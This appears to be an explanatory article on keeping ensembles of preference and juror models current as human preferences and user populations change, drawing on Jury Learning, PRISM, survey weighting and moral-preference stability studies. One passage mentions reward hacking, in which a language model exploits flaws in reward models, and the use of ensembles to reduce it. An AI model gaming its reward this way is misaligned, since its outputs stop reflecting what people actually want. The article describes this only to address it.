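# Keeping ensembles of preference models current as human preferences drift

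## What an ensemble of preference models is, and how it goes out of date

An ensemble of preference models is a set of statistical models that each predict which outputs of an AI system one person, or one kind of person, would prefer. Developers can use it to train a chatbot or to choose among its draft answers, so that the result reflects a range of preferences rather than an average. Each model is built from judgements made at a particular time. People change their minds, new users arrive and annotators drop out, so the ensemble gradually stops matching the people it is meant to represent. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep it current, but most of the evidence for them comes from prototypes, simulations and short studies.

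### One question, two answers, three annotators

A user asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer is 356 words long and goes through a numbered list of factors, while the other takes 53 words and amounts to "it depends on the person". *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this real pair to illustrate disagreement over length. Suppose that three annotators, people whom a developer pays to compare answers, look at it. Ana and Ben pick the short answer and Chloe picks the long one, and none of them has made a mistake.

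Pairwise preference data consists of records like this, each with a prompt, two responses and one person's pick. Many developers collapse the three picks into a majority label, "short wins", which discards Chloe's view. Others keep all three picks but drop the names.

Pairs like this are common. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several annotators judged each comparison, and found diverging preferences in 39% of the roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the roughly 12,000 in HelpSteer2. They traced over 75% of the disagreements to causes such as length, complexity or a prompt that left the task open. That share is rough because it rests on hand-labelled samples, and the labellers agreed only moderately about the causes. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that an annotator who disagrees with the rest is adding noise.

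### From comparisons to scores

A reward model gives an AI output a score meant to reflect how much people prefer it. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(i) is the score of answer i. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For the necklace pair, the short answer was picked twice and the other once, so the best fit is a gap of about 0.69 in favour of the short answer, because σ(0.69) ≈ 0.67.

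A reward model's predicted probability that people will prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change that probability, so the raw scores of two separate reward models need not share a scale. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) had to add a term to the training objective before they could take a median across models. Systems that use a voting rule to combine the models' rankings, rather than their scores, avoid the problem.

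The 0.67 can be read in two ways. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) follows most of the field in using the formula to describe one fallible chooser who errs more often when two options are close. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes another reading, in which the randomness comes from drawing an annotator at random from a population. Pooled data cannot separate the two. Suppose Ana and Ben each favour the short answer by a gap of 2, and Chloe favours the long one by a gap of 2. Over many repetitions the short answer wins 63% of the time, just as it would if all three favoured it by a gap of 0.52. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) states the general result that, without annotator identities, infinitely many different mixtures of people fit the same pooled percentages.

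Zhang and colleagues found that pooled Bradley-Terry reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when the models were trained on every annotator's individual judgement.

The alternative is to fit one model per annotator. A juror model is a reward model or classifier that predicts one annotator's judgements, and a jury is the set of juror models, drawn from a larger juror pool, whose judgements a system combines for a given decision. In the necklace case there are three juror models, and Chloe's still ranks the long answer first. The developer can refit her model if she changes her mind, or retire it if she stops being a user. With a pooled model, the developer can make either change only by retraining on different data. This is the main reason why keeping up with people's preferences so often becomes a question of recording who gave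 each answer.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared pooled and individual reward models on a dataset with eight simulated users, one of whom agreed with the majority on only 33% of comparisons. The pooled model failed that user, while the individual model preserved the minority view. A hybrid method that shares information between users did up to 6% better on average but only partly preserved that user's view. Tuning a model to individuals also lowered its results on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%. The simulated users were existing reward models that never contradict themselves, so real people will be harder to fit.

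### What developers do with the scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of preference data. Developers collect comparisons from many people, fit one reward model to all the comparisons, and train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Training maximises the expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the original. This penalty keeps the model near its starting point, and a larger λ keeps it closer.

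Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The tuned model's probabilities implicitly define a reward, which is why the taxonomy in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists DPO models as one class of reward model.

In their standard form, RLHF and DPO both pool everyone's comparisons to train a single model. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe this as building a model for a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain all the comparisons at once, and in their analysis DPO is equivalent to RLHF. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that with unlimited data and evenly drawn pairs, the pooled model ranks answers by their average chance of beating the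 other answers. This is the Borda count, an old voting rule. RLHF therefore already works somewhat like an election, though nobody chose the voting rule or recorded who the voters were.

One example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most of them prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but does much greater harm to the students who need the grant. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous comparisons do not determine the average benefit across users, so a better fitting method could not recover it from the same records.

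Freedman concludes that developers should aggregate explicitly, with identifiable juror models and a stated rule that outsiders can audit. She also warns that a jury frozen at one date preserves the values of that date. Her hypothetical example is an AI system aligned in 1956 to the values of the scientists at the Dartmouth summer workshop and still in use today.

### Juries and error-reducing ensembles

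Machine-learning researchers also use the word "ensemble" for something different, a set of copies of one reward model. For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models on the same data, varying only the random seeds. On data similar to the training data, the models' accuracies varied by only about one percentage point. But when the researchers used the models to choose the best of 16 new outputs in summarisation and helpful dialogue, two models with different pretraining seeds made different choices more than half the time.

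All the copies estimate the same quantity, so disagreement among them is a sign of error. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore averaged the scores, or marked an answer down when the copies disagreed about it. This made the language model less able to exploit flaws in any single copy (reward hacking), but did not eliminate the problem, because all the copies shared some flaws. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about such ensembles. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses the spread between copies to measure the reward model's uncertainty in a system that selects which comparisons to collect.

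In a jury, disagreement between models shows how people's preferences differ. Marking down the long necklace answer because Chloe's model and Ben's model disagree would lower its score just because it is a matter of taste. The two designs also age differently. Training copies with new seeds doesn't account for changes in people's preferences, and retraining every copy on last year's data only estimates last year's preferences more precisely.

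Halpern and colleagues look for a small set of reward functions whose split on each pair of answers matches the split among annotators. If 30% of people prefer an answer, reward functions carrying 30% of the weight should favor it too. They prove that the number of functions required grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated average squared error. The set represents the range of opinion well, but its members don't correspond to particular people. When the percentages change, the developer can refit the whole set and still not know whose preferences changed. The rest of this subject mostly concerns juries of identifiable people, where the developer can tell.

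### How a jury goes out of date

Suppose that a year after building an ensemble, developers ask a new sample of users to compare some current answers, and the ensemble predicts their choices noticeably worse than before. Part of that error may be staleness, which is error that comes from using models or data from an earlier time. The worse predictions could have several quite different causes, which call for different repairs.

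Ben may have changed his mind, in which case his juror model was once right about him, is now wrong, and can be corrected by interviewing him again. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, notes that preferences drift both during and after labelling, which is a problem for anyone who collects a label once and trains on it repeatedly. Researchers disagree about how often adults change their views durably. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, analysed 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey whose panels put the same questions to the same people three times, about two years apart. For each question and panel, they tested whether the answers better fitted people changing their views and keeping the change, or people fluctuating around a fixed baseline. The fixed baseline fitted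 better in 71% of cases and lasting change in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. The three items that showed lasting change in every panel were habits more than opinions: reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to bars.

Four years is a short period, however. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) contrasts such findings with growing evidence from longer panels that attitudes do change after major life transitions. Together, these findings suggest that most people re-interviewed after a year would hold the same attitudes, but that a ten-year gap between interviews would be hard to justify. Neither study covered chatbot answers, and preferences about those may well be less stable than views on civil liberties.

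The population of users can also change while Ana, Ben and Chloe's preferences stay the same. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users whose first names were classifiable, 37% had typically feminine names in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025. By May 2025, adoption was growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. A jury recruited in January 2024 could predict every one of its members perfectly and still misstate what users want if the newcomers' preferences differ. The usage figures do not show whether they do. If they do, the developers have to recruit new jurors, because re-interviewing the old ones would not capture the newcomers' preferences.

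A third possibility is that the jury never matched the population, or stopped matching it as members dropped out. A jury that was skewed from the start isn't strictly stale, but the symptom is the same. The choice of jurors can matter a good deal. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the crowdworkers and the screened experts who annotated MultiPref, and found that the two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where each group was internally unanimous. Both groups produced the same overall ranking of the six AI models in the dataset, so a summary table would have hidden the difference.

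If the missing kind of person is scarce in the pool but not absent, developers can reweight the jurors they have instead of interviewing new ones. For example, if 37% of jurors have typically feminine names but 52% of users do, counting each of those jurors 52/37 ≈ 1.4 times and each of the others 48/63 ≈ 0.76 times restores the balance. Vaisey and Kiley used weights of this kind to adjust for people who left the survey panels. They note that if some unrecorded trait makes people both more likely to quit and more likely to change their views, weighting on recorded traits will miss it. Weighting also can't help a group with nobody in the pool, so the developers would have to recruit people from that group.

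An ensemble can go out of date because its questions are old, even if the people who answered them are still the right ones to ask. *How People Use ChatGPT*, the working paper behind OpenAI's figures, reports that non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of all use. Juror models fitted to comparisons of business emails have little relevant data to draw on when users ask for personal advice. The system's answers also change, partly because of the training itself. Optimising a language model against a reward model pushes its outputs away from those that the annotators saw, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models that had performed almost identically start to disagree on such outputs. In this case, developers need to ask the same people new questions about the kinds of output that the system now produces.

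Finally, the person's preference may not have changed, because people asked the same thing twice do not always give the same answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone whose scores for two options differ by a steady 2 picks the favourite 88% of the time, and so gives matching answers on only about 79% of repeated questions. The other 21% look like changes of mind. The right response is to leave the juror model alone, or at most to add the new answer to the old one, because refitting on the latest answer alone replaces one noisy answer with another. Two interviews cannot show whether a switch was a real change or noise. Vaisey and Kiley put the minimum at three, since only a third answer can show whether the second one lasted.

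## Jury Learning and the problem of who is represented

The idea of an explicit jury comes from content moderation. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a classifier for toxic online comments that predicts how each of thousands of annotators would rate a comment and lets an operator choose which annotators' predicted ratings count. Majority labels work badly for harassment, where a large minority often sees the same comment differently, though they work well for recognising objects in photographs. An earlier system, WeBuildAI, gave each stakeholder a model with one vote, but stakeholders had to design those models themselves, whereas Gordon and colleagues fitted their juror models to existing ratings.

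Jury Learning makes it easy to change who is on the jury, but it helps much less when the jurors' views change, and it can include only people who have already been recruited.

### Learning a juror from twenty ratings

The ratings came from a public dataset of 107,620 social media comments. Five annotators from a pool of 17,280 rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Every annotator rated at least 20 comments, and few rated more. Annotators also reported their gender, race, education, political affiliation and age, whether they had children, and whether religion was important to them. If a rating of 1 or more counts as "toxic", two annotators of the same comment disagree 35.9% of the time.

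Twenty ratings are far too few to train a language model for one person, so Gordon and colleagues borrowed a design from recommender systems. A film service can guess what someone will think of a film from the few they have rated, because other people with similar tastes have rated many more. Moderation is harder because nobody has rated a new comment yet, so the system has to work from the comment's text.

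The Jury Learning model combines three kinds of input to predict how a particular annotator would rate a comment. BERTweet, a language model pretrained on English tweets, turns the comment into a list of numbers (an embedding) that reflects its content. Each annotator and each demographic group also has an embedding. The group embeddings draw on the ratings of everyone in the group, while the annotator embedding represents how one person differs from the groups they belong to. A "deep and cross network" takes these embeddings joined end to end. Its cross layers multiply entries together, so the effect of one input can depend on another. For example, an annotator might be lenient about swearing but strict about comments on religion. Its ordinary dense layers capture patterns that simple products miss. The network outputs one number, the annotator's predicted rating.

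Gordon and colleagues trained the whole model for two passes over the data, minimising squared error. They then froze BERTweet, which overfits quickly, and trained the rest for eight more passes.

Sharing most of the model between annotators matters a good deal. In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) tested the alternative of giving each annotator a separate final layer on top of a shared text model. They measured accuracy with F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms. On tweets labelled for offensiveness, separate layers scored 61.9 at predicting individual annotators, while a model that ignored identity and learned only the majority label scored 66.8. The separate layers for people who had given few labels were under-trained. Adding an annotator embedding to the text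 embedding and passing the sum to one shared classifier raised the score to 69.7. The methods ranked in the same order on a racial-bias dataset, but on a third dataset, about irony, the differences were mostly too small to distinguish from noise.

### Seats, draws and verdicts

The operator of a Jury Learning system specifies a person or a set of characteristics, such as "conservative" or "Black woman", for each seat on a jury of fixed size, by default twelve. The system draws annotators who match, predicts how toxic each would rate a comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats the draw many times (100 in the evaluation) and takes the median of the jury averages as the verdict, so a few badly predicted jurors can't decide the outcome. A median of 1 or more means "toxic". The operator also sees what share of the juries agreed, for example that 85% found the comment toxic.

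The allotment can depend on the comment. An operator might keep six seats fixed and give the other six to women whenever a post mentions #metoo. She can also ask how close a verdict was. The system searches for a "counterfactual jury", which is the smallest change in seats that would reverse the decision. If p(k) is the number of seats that group k has now and p\*(k) the number after the change, it minimises

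Σ (p(k) − p\*(k))²

while keeping the total at twelve and pushing the average rating across the threshold. Suppose that group A's predicted rating of a comment is 0.8 and group B's is 1.5. A jury with nine A seats and three B seats averages 0.975, so the comment stays up. Moving a single seat from A to B raises the average to 1.03 and the comment comes down. For anyone maintaining a jury over time this is useful to know, because it identifies the decisions that a modest change in the user population would reverse.

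The system lets an operator choose only jurors who agree with her. Gordon and colleagues concede that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier, and recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries so outsiders can object.

### How accurate the juror models are

On comments that were not in the training data, the juror models missed a person's actual rating by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier that used the same language model but gave one answer for everybody missed by 0.90. The standard classifier was also less accurate for some groups than others, with an average error of 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators. The juror models' errors for the same two groups were 0.62 and 0.65.

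Gordon and colleagues also trained a version that was given each annotator's demographic groups but not their identity. Its error was 0.81. Group membership therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement from 0.90 to 0.61, and the rest came from identifying the individual annotator. This is probably the study's most important result for representation, because operators assign most seats by group.

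No comment in the dataset had twelve ratings, so Gordon and colleagues tested whole juries using 550 panels of ten annotators who had rated the same comment. They compared each panel's predicted average rating with the real one. The error was 0.27, against 0.41 for the standard classifier. If the ten juror models had made independent mistakes, averaging should have cut an error of 0.61 to about 0.19. The comparison is rough because comments with ten ratings may not be typical, but it suggests that the juror models share some mistakes, which drawing more juries from the same models would not remove.

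To see what juries people would choose, the researchers recruited 18 moderators, mostly from Discord and Reddit, and analysed the juries of 16. Each moderator allotted twelve seats for a hypothetical platform. Compared with juries drawn in proportion to the dataset, whose annotators were 74% White, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. The researchers left out about 4% of the specified seats because the dataset had too few people with the requested combination of traits.

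These juries reversed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose decisions were reversed, compared with 37.2% for the other comments. However, the 13.6% reflects two changes: the moderators' juries had a different mix of people from the dataset, and they modeled each juror individually, while the standard classifier used one model for everybody. A comparison with a jury that matched the dataset's proportions would show how much of the figure comes from the choice of jurors.

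### New jurors and old ratings

A new user would have to answer the same demographic questions as everyone else and rate a batch of comments. The operator would then have to retrain the model, because it has annotator embeddings only for people in the training data. Gordon and colleagues give no procedure for adding someone after training. Until the new user had rated some comments, the system could treat them only as a member of their groups, so its error would probably be nearer 0.81 than 0.61. Every annotator in the dataset had supplied at least 20 ratings, so the results don't show how few would be enough.

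People already in the pool pose a different difficulty, because the model receives a comment, an annotator and the annotator's groups, but no date. Suppose that Ana gave ten jokes of a certain kind a 0 in 2021 and ten similar jokes a 3 in 2024. Training on squared error pulls her juror model towards 1.5, a rating she never gave. Deleting the 2021 ratings might fix this, as might registering the Ana of 2024 as a second annotator with her own embedding, but Gordon and colleagues tested neither. The demographic records also go out of date. Ana's age bracket, politics and parental status date from the day she filled in the form, so the system may later seat her as a juror for a group she has left.

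The system does let operators quickly change how jury seats are allocated. Gordon and colleagues complain that ordinary classifiers give practitioners no way to change whose views count when tasks or culture change. With juror models, an operator who learns that half her users are now over 50 can change the seats the same afternoon, without collecting data or training a model. But she still relies on what people over 50 thought when they rated the comments, and she assumes that the over-50s in her pool resemble those on her platform.

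### Three ways to be missing

The second assumption is often the weaker one, as a much broader dataset shows. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through the crowdwork site Prolific in late 2023. The participants described themselves in a survey, then wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four of 21 language models at a time. They gave 68,371 ratings, each linked to an anonymous identifier, so a developer could in principle fit a juror model to each participant. This was a great improvement on early RLHF work, where 28 people, all living in the United States, had supplied more than 80% of the feedback in one widely used dataset.

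Even so, Kirk and colleagues describe their sample as skewed towards White, Western and educated people, and it contains only English speakers. About 65% of participants were White, 59% had a university degree and 48% lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. PRISM has examples of three of the ways a pool can fail to represent a population.

Some people could not take part because participants needed fluent English, a Prolific account and a laptop or desktop computer (the task did not run on phones). Prolific had 6,584 eligible workers in Africa, all of them in South Africa, and no participant lived in India, China, Nigeria or Brazil. More invitations through Prolific would not have reached people who were not on the site. Reaching them would take another recruitment channel and, in many cases, another language.

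Others joined but left early. Of the 1,500 participants, 104 completed the survey but had no conversations with the models. A headcount would include them, but they gave no ratings from which to build a juror model. The losses grow with time. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) re-recruited 530 of the original participants two years later. Dropout is easier to study than non-recruitment because the researchers know the age, country and stated preferences of those who left, and can check whether they differ from those who stayed.

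In the third case, the seat is filled by someone who does not think like the people she is supposed to represent. Broad categories make this likely. For example, a "Middle East" seat drawn from PRISM would go to someone from Israel 94% of the time. Finer categories help only partly, because people within them still differ in experience and outlook. Mokhberian and colleagues cite a study in which amateur annotators were more likely to label content as racist or sexist than annotators with a background in feminism and anti-racism activism, a background that no demographic form would have asked about. The error of 0.81 for the groups-only version of Jury Learning is consistent with this. Demographic categories carry some information about jurors' opinions, but most of the differences between jurors come from other factors.

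A jury's composition still affects people who are not on it. Kirk and colleagues drew random groups from their US sample, let each group choose the language model it rated highest, and calculated how well that choice suited everybody else. Larger groups generally chose better than smaller ones. Groups of 100 men made worse choices for the US sample as a whole than representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 White people appeared to choose slightly better for the whole sample than representative groups did, but their choices left non-White participants worse off, so an operator who monitored only average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White jury.

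### Quotas and weights

A quota sets how many people to recruit from each category before data collection begins. In the UK and the US, Kirk and colleagues used samples of at least 300 people matched to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they limited each country to 100 places and balanced the genders where they could. Quotas ensure that a sample includes enough members of small groups to study, which no later calculation can do. But they cannot control which members of a group take part. Any 60-year-old can fill a place for that age, including one who speaks fluent English and owns a laptop. Quotas are also approximate in practice, and even the census-matched samples departed from recent census figures and needed partial correction afterwards.

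Post-stratification, the reweighting described earlier for users' first names, acts after the data are in. Every member of a group (a stratum) gets the weight

w = (group's share of the population) / (group's share of the pool).

Suppose a pool of 100 jurors, 70 from group A and 30 from group B, must represent a population split evenly between the two. Each A juror gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.714 and each B juror 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 1.667, so that each group's weights add up to 50. If 60% of the A jurors and 30% of the B jurors prefer short answers, a plain count gives 42 + 9 = 51 votes out of 100 for short answers, a narrow majority. The weighted share is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%, so short answers lose.

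Weighting has a price, because the result now depends heavily on 30 people. A standard approximation, due to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, expresses the price as an effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 100² / (70 × 0.714² + 30 × 1.667²) ≈ 10,000 / 119 ≈ 84.

The 100 weighted jurors give about as much precision as 84 unweighted ones. For an opinion that divides people evenly, the standard error rises from 5 percentage points to about 5.5, a small loss of precision in exchange for removing the imbalance. A worse imbalance reduces precision far more. With 95 A jurors and 5 B jurors, each B juror has a weight of 10 and the effective sample size falls to 19. Even before weighting, a pool of 100 is not large. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 participants gave noisy rankings of the 21 language models.

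Seats in Jury Learning do almost the same job as weights. If an operator reserves six seats for A and six for B and draws 100 juries from this pool, each A juror sits on about 8.6 juries and each B juror on 20. The ratio is 2.33, the same as the ratio of the two weights. The 100 draws reuse the same 30 B jurors, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. The share of juries that agree on a verdict shows how much the verdict depends on who is drawn from the pool, but not whether the pool is right. The formula for effective sample size also treats each juror's opinion as known. If the juror models for group B share a mistake, that mistake counts for half of the result.

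Post-stratification makes an ensemble easy to keep current. When the population moves from an even split to 40% A and 60% B, the developer only has to recompute two weights. She needs up-to-date population figures, which the operator of a private platform may have but an outside researcher usually does not. She also has to assume that the B people in the pool resemble the B people outside it.

That assumption fails completely for an opinion that nobody in the pool holds. Suppose that a fifth of group B read English with difficulty and want every answer in simple words. They make up 10% of the population. Recruitment required fluent English, so none of the 30 B jurors shares this preference, and neither does anyone in A. The weighted share in favour is

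(70 × 0.714 × 0 + 30 × 1.667 × 0) / 100 = 0.

Any other set of weights also gives zero. The 30 fluent jurors now represent half of the population, including people whose needs they do not share, so an operator may become more confident that group B's views have been counted. The operator cannot detect the problem from the effective sample size, which is still 84.

### Seats for shared opinions

Quotas and post-stratification both need somebody to name the groups in advance. Justified representation, a condition from the theory of committee elections, defines the groups by what people want. Suppose n people each list the candidates they approve of for a committee with k seats. The condition requires that in any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same candidate, at least one person approves of a committee member.

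For a jury, the candidates are the juror models, and a person could "approve" of any juror model that agrees with her own choices often enough, say 80% of the time. Take the same pool of 100 people and a jury of ten. Twelve of the people, eight from A and four from B, care most about detailed answers, and all twelve approve of the same juror model. Five A seats and five B seats satisfy a demographic quota, but if the system fills them at random, about one jury in four will contain none of the twelve. Justified representation requires that at least one of the twelve approve of some juror model on the jury, since twelve is more than 100/10.

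A simple procedure meets the condition. Each round fills one seat with the juror model that the most remaining people approve of, then sets those people aside. This repeats until the seats run out. If ten people who all approved of the same candidate were still left at the end, each of the ten rounds must have set aside at least ten people. But that would account for all 100 people, so nobody could be left.

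Justified representation guarantees less than its name suggests. Nine people who agree are not guaranteed a juror, and a group of twelve counts as represented once one member approves of a juror. Stronger versions of the condition guarantee larger groups more representation. One juror in ten will still lose most majority votes, so a developer who wants minorities to affect decisions also has to consider the voting rule. The voters and candidates both come from the pool, so the people who need simple words are still missing. Justified representation can add an opinion that is in the pool but missing from the jury, which demographic weights may fail to do. Like the weights, it needs recalculating when people's preferences change.

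### Choosing whom to ask

If only new answers can fill a gap in a pool, it makes sense to choose carefully whom to ask. Ordinary active learning saves money by choosing the most informative texts to label. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that also chooses who labels each text. One rule picks the available annotator who has most often used the rarest label so far, another picks the one whose previously labelled texts differ most from the new one, and a third picks the one least similar to the other available annotators. The rules use annotators' labelling histories because demographic traits alone do not capture the diversity of opinion. The method predicts the spread of labels for a text instead of modelling each person as a juror, but jury learning also requires deciding whom to ask.

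The benefits depended heavily on the pool. They were clearest in a dataset of 990 chatbot conversations, where 172 people had judged whether the replies were safe, with about 73 judgements per conversation. Choosing annotators used 30% to 38% fewer labels than the full set, whereas ordinary active learning used almost as many. Choosing annotators also raised F1 for the 10% of annotators whom the model predicted worst, from 12.3 with all the labels to as much as 18.4, which is still very poor.

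On tweets with about four labels each, choosing annotators saved at most 5.6% of the labels, and ordinary active learning could save more. On a hate-speech dataset with about three labels per comment, both methods saved a great deal, with little difference between them. The hate-speech dataset had around 8,000 annotators, far more than the 172 who judged the chatbot conversations, but there were few to choose from for any given comment. Many different people therefore have to be available to answer the same question, and a large membership alone does not ensure this.

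Searching too hard for dissent can also exaggerate it. Van der Meer and colleagues checked how often the disagreement among the labels collected so far matched the disagreement among all the labels for the same conversation. Near the end of collection, the two matched for 64% of conversations when annotators were chosen at random. They matched for only 17% under the rule that sought out the least typical annotators, because it made people look more divided than they were. A developer who used this rule to refresh a juror pool could mistake the effect of her own sampling for preference drift.

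All of these results come from simulations that replayed existing labels, so every annotator a rule selected was certain to answer. In practice, some people don't answer, and those with the rarest views may well be the hardest to reach.

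## The kidney-allocation study: real change or noise

A juror who answers an old question differently may have changed her mind or may only be wavering. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied this problem by asking more than 400 people the same moral questions several times within two weeks. Participants chose which of two patients should receive a donated kidney, much as people choose between two chatbot answers in preference data.

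### The same patients, up to ten times

In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients and chose who should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient: child dependants, life years gained from a transplant, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and the chance of rejecting the organ. The researchers drew most pairs at random. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, so anyone who finished five sessions judged each of them ten times. The researchers varied the order of the features and the left-right position of the patients to make repeats harder to recognise.

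The six repeated pairs differed in difficulty. In two pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and four were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient.

Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 (29%) gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 did so in all five. The results cover only the 404. People who return for several 22-minute surveys and pass every attention check are probably more careful than those who don't, so the original group may well have been less consistent than these 404 were.

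### Measuring stability

Keswani and colleagues defined response stability, for one participant and one repeated pair, as

RS = (times the participant chose their more frequent choice) / (times they saw the pair).

Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten scores 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.5, but guessing usually scores higher because one patient tends to be picked more often by chance. A person who tossed a coin for each of six showings would score about 0.66 on average.

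Model stability compares whole patterns of choice. The researchers fitted a logistic model, which gives each feature a weight, to a participant's 60 answers from each session. They then had the models from two sessions choose between the same 10,000 random pairs of patients. Since two unrelated models would agree fairly often by chance, the measure corrects for that:

MS = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

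If two models agree on 85% of pairs when chance would produce 50%, model stability is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7.

On average, participants departed from their usual choice about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent on the two lopsided pairs, and less consistent when their own feature weights made the two patients nearly equal or when they relied on many features. Longer deliberation went with slightly less stability, so haste doesn't seem to be the main explanation. Models fitted to different sessions agreed less as the time between sessions grew, but the rank correlation was weak (−0.12), though clearly different from zero.

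Unstable participants were harder to predict. Neural networks trained separately on each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a single GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, but this model made more errors in every group. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers grouped people. They measured stability by the consistency of the same answers that the models had to predict, and inconsistent answers are harder for any model to predict.

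### How much change noise can produce

Suppose that Ana always prefers patient A in a given pair, but departs from that preference 10% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of her answers differ when exactly one of them departs from it, and the chance of that is

2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

A developer who repeats 100 such questions should expect 18 answers to change even if nobody changes their mind. Response stability counts how often a person departs from their usual choice, rather than how often two of their answers differ. If the 6% to 20% in the kidney study were all noise of this kind, two answers to the same question would differ roughly 11% to 32% of the time. The headline figure is therefore consistent with nobody having changed their mind.

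Independent noise does not grow with time, however. Ana's answers would differ 18% of the time whether two minutes or two weeks separated them, while lasting changes accumulate. Asking a question twice in one session therefore gives a baseline. If d₁ is the share of mismatches within a session, d₂ the share between sessions, and c the share of preferences that really reversed in between, then

d₂ = d₁(1 − c) + (1 − d₁)c, so c = (d₂ − d₁) / (1 − 2d₁).

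If 18% of repeated answers mismatch within sessions and 21.2% mismatch between them, then c, the share of preferences that really changed between sessions, is (0.212 − 0.18) / (1 − 2 × 0.18) = 5%. This estimate will be too high if people remember their earlier answer within a session and repeat it. The kidney study repeated questions both within and between sessions, but its measure of response stability pools the two, so we can't tell from the 6% to 20% range how much is real change and how much is noise.

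This calculation works for a population but hardly for one juror. Over 20 repeated questions, a 5% rate of real change raises Ana's expected number of changed answers from 3.6 to 4.2, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

Comparing refitted models also fails to separate real change from noise, as a smaller predecessor of the study shows. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran up to ten sessions over two weeks and analysed 19 participants in one experiment and 52 in another. They also simulated a decision-maker that applied a fixed list of rules without error, and fitted models to its answers from different sessions. Those models made the same prediction for only about 88% of new pairs, because 60 answers are too few to determine even a perfectly consistent rule. For models of the same real person, the figure was about 80%. Boerstler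 and colleagues took the difference as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session. But ordinary noise in people's answers would also lower agreement, and the 88% figure doesn't account for it because the simulated decision-maker made no errors.

Models of different people agreed on about 74% of pairs, surprisingly close to the 80% for models of the same person. The comparison is uneven, though, because the models of different people had much less sampling error. Each of them drew on all of a person's sessions, while each model in the same-person comparison drew on just one.

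The fall in agreement over time is better evidence of real change, since neither steady noise nor small samples would produce it. Keswani and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For participants who were unstable on both measures, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of four cases. For models trained on the first session, the fitted error rate rose by roughly three percentage points when the number of questions grew tenfold. Practice with an unfamiliar task could explain some of this, without any change in what participants valued.

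### Close calls

In the larger of the two earlier experiments, people were at least 99% stable on uncontroversial pairs and 86% to 88% stable on controversial ones. Misclicks do not explain the difference, because a window asked participants to confirm every choice and they went back in under 2% of trials. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice.

Boerstler and colleagues suggest that some participants were indifferent. Someone who cares equally about two patients may pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday while applying the same principles. A juror model based on the Bradley-Terry formula can represent this indifference by giving the two patients nearly equal scores, but a developer who treats each answer as the juror's settled view will record a reversal.

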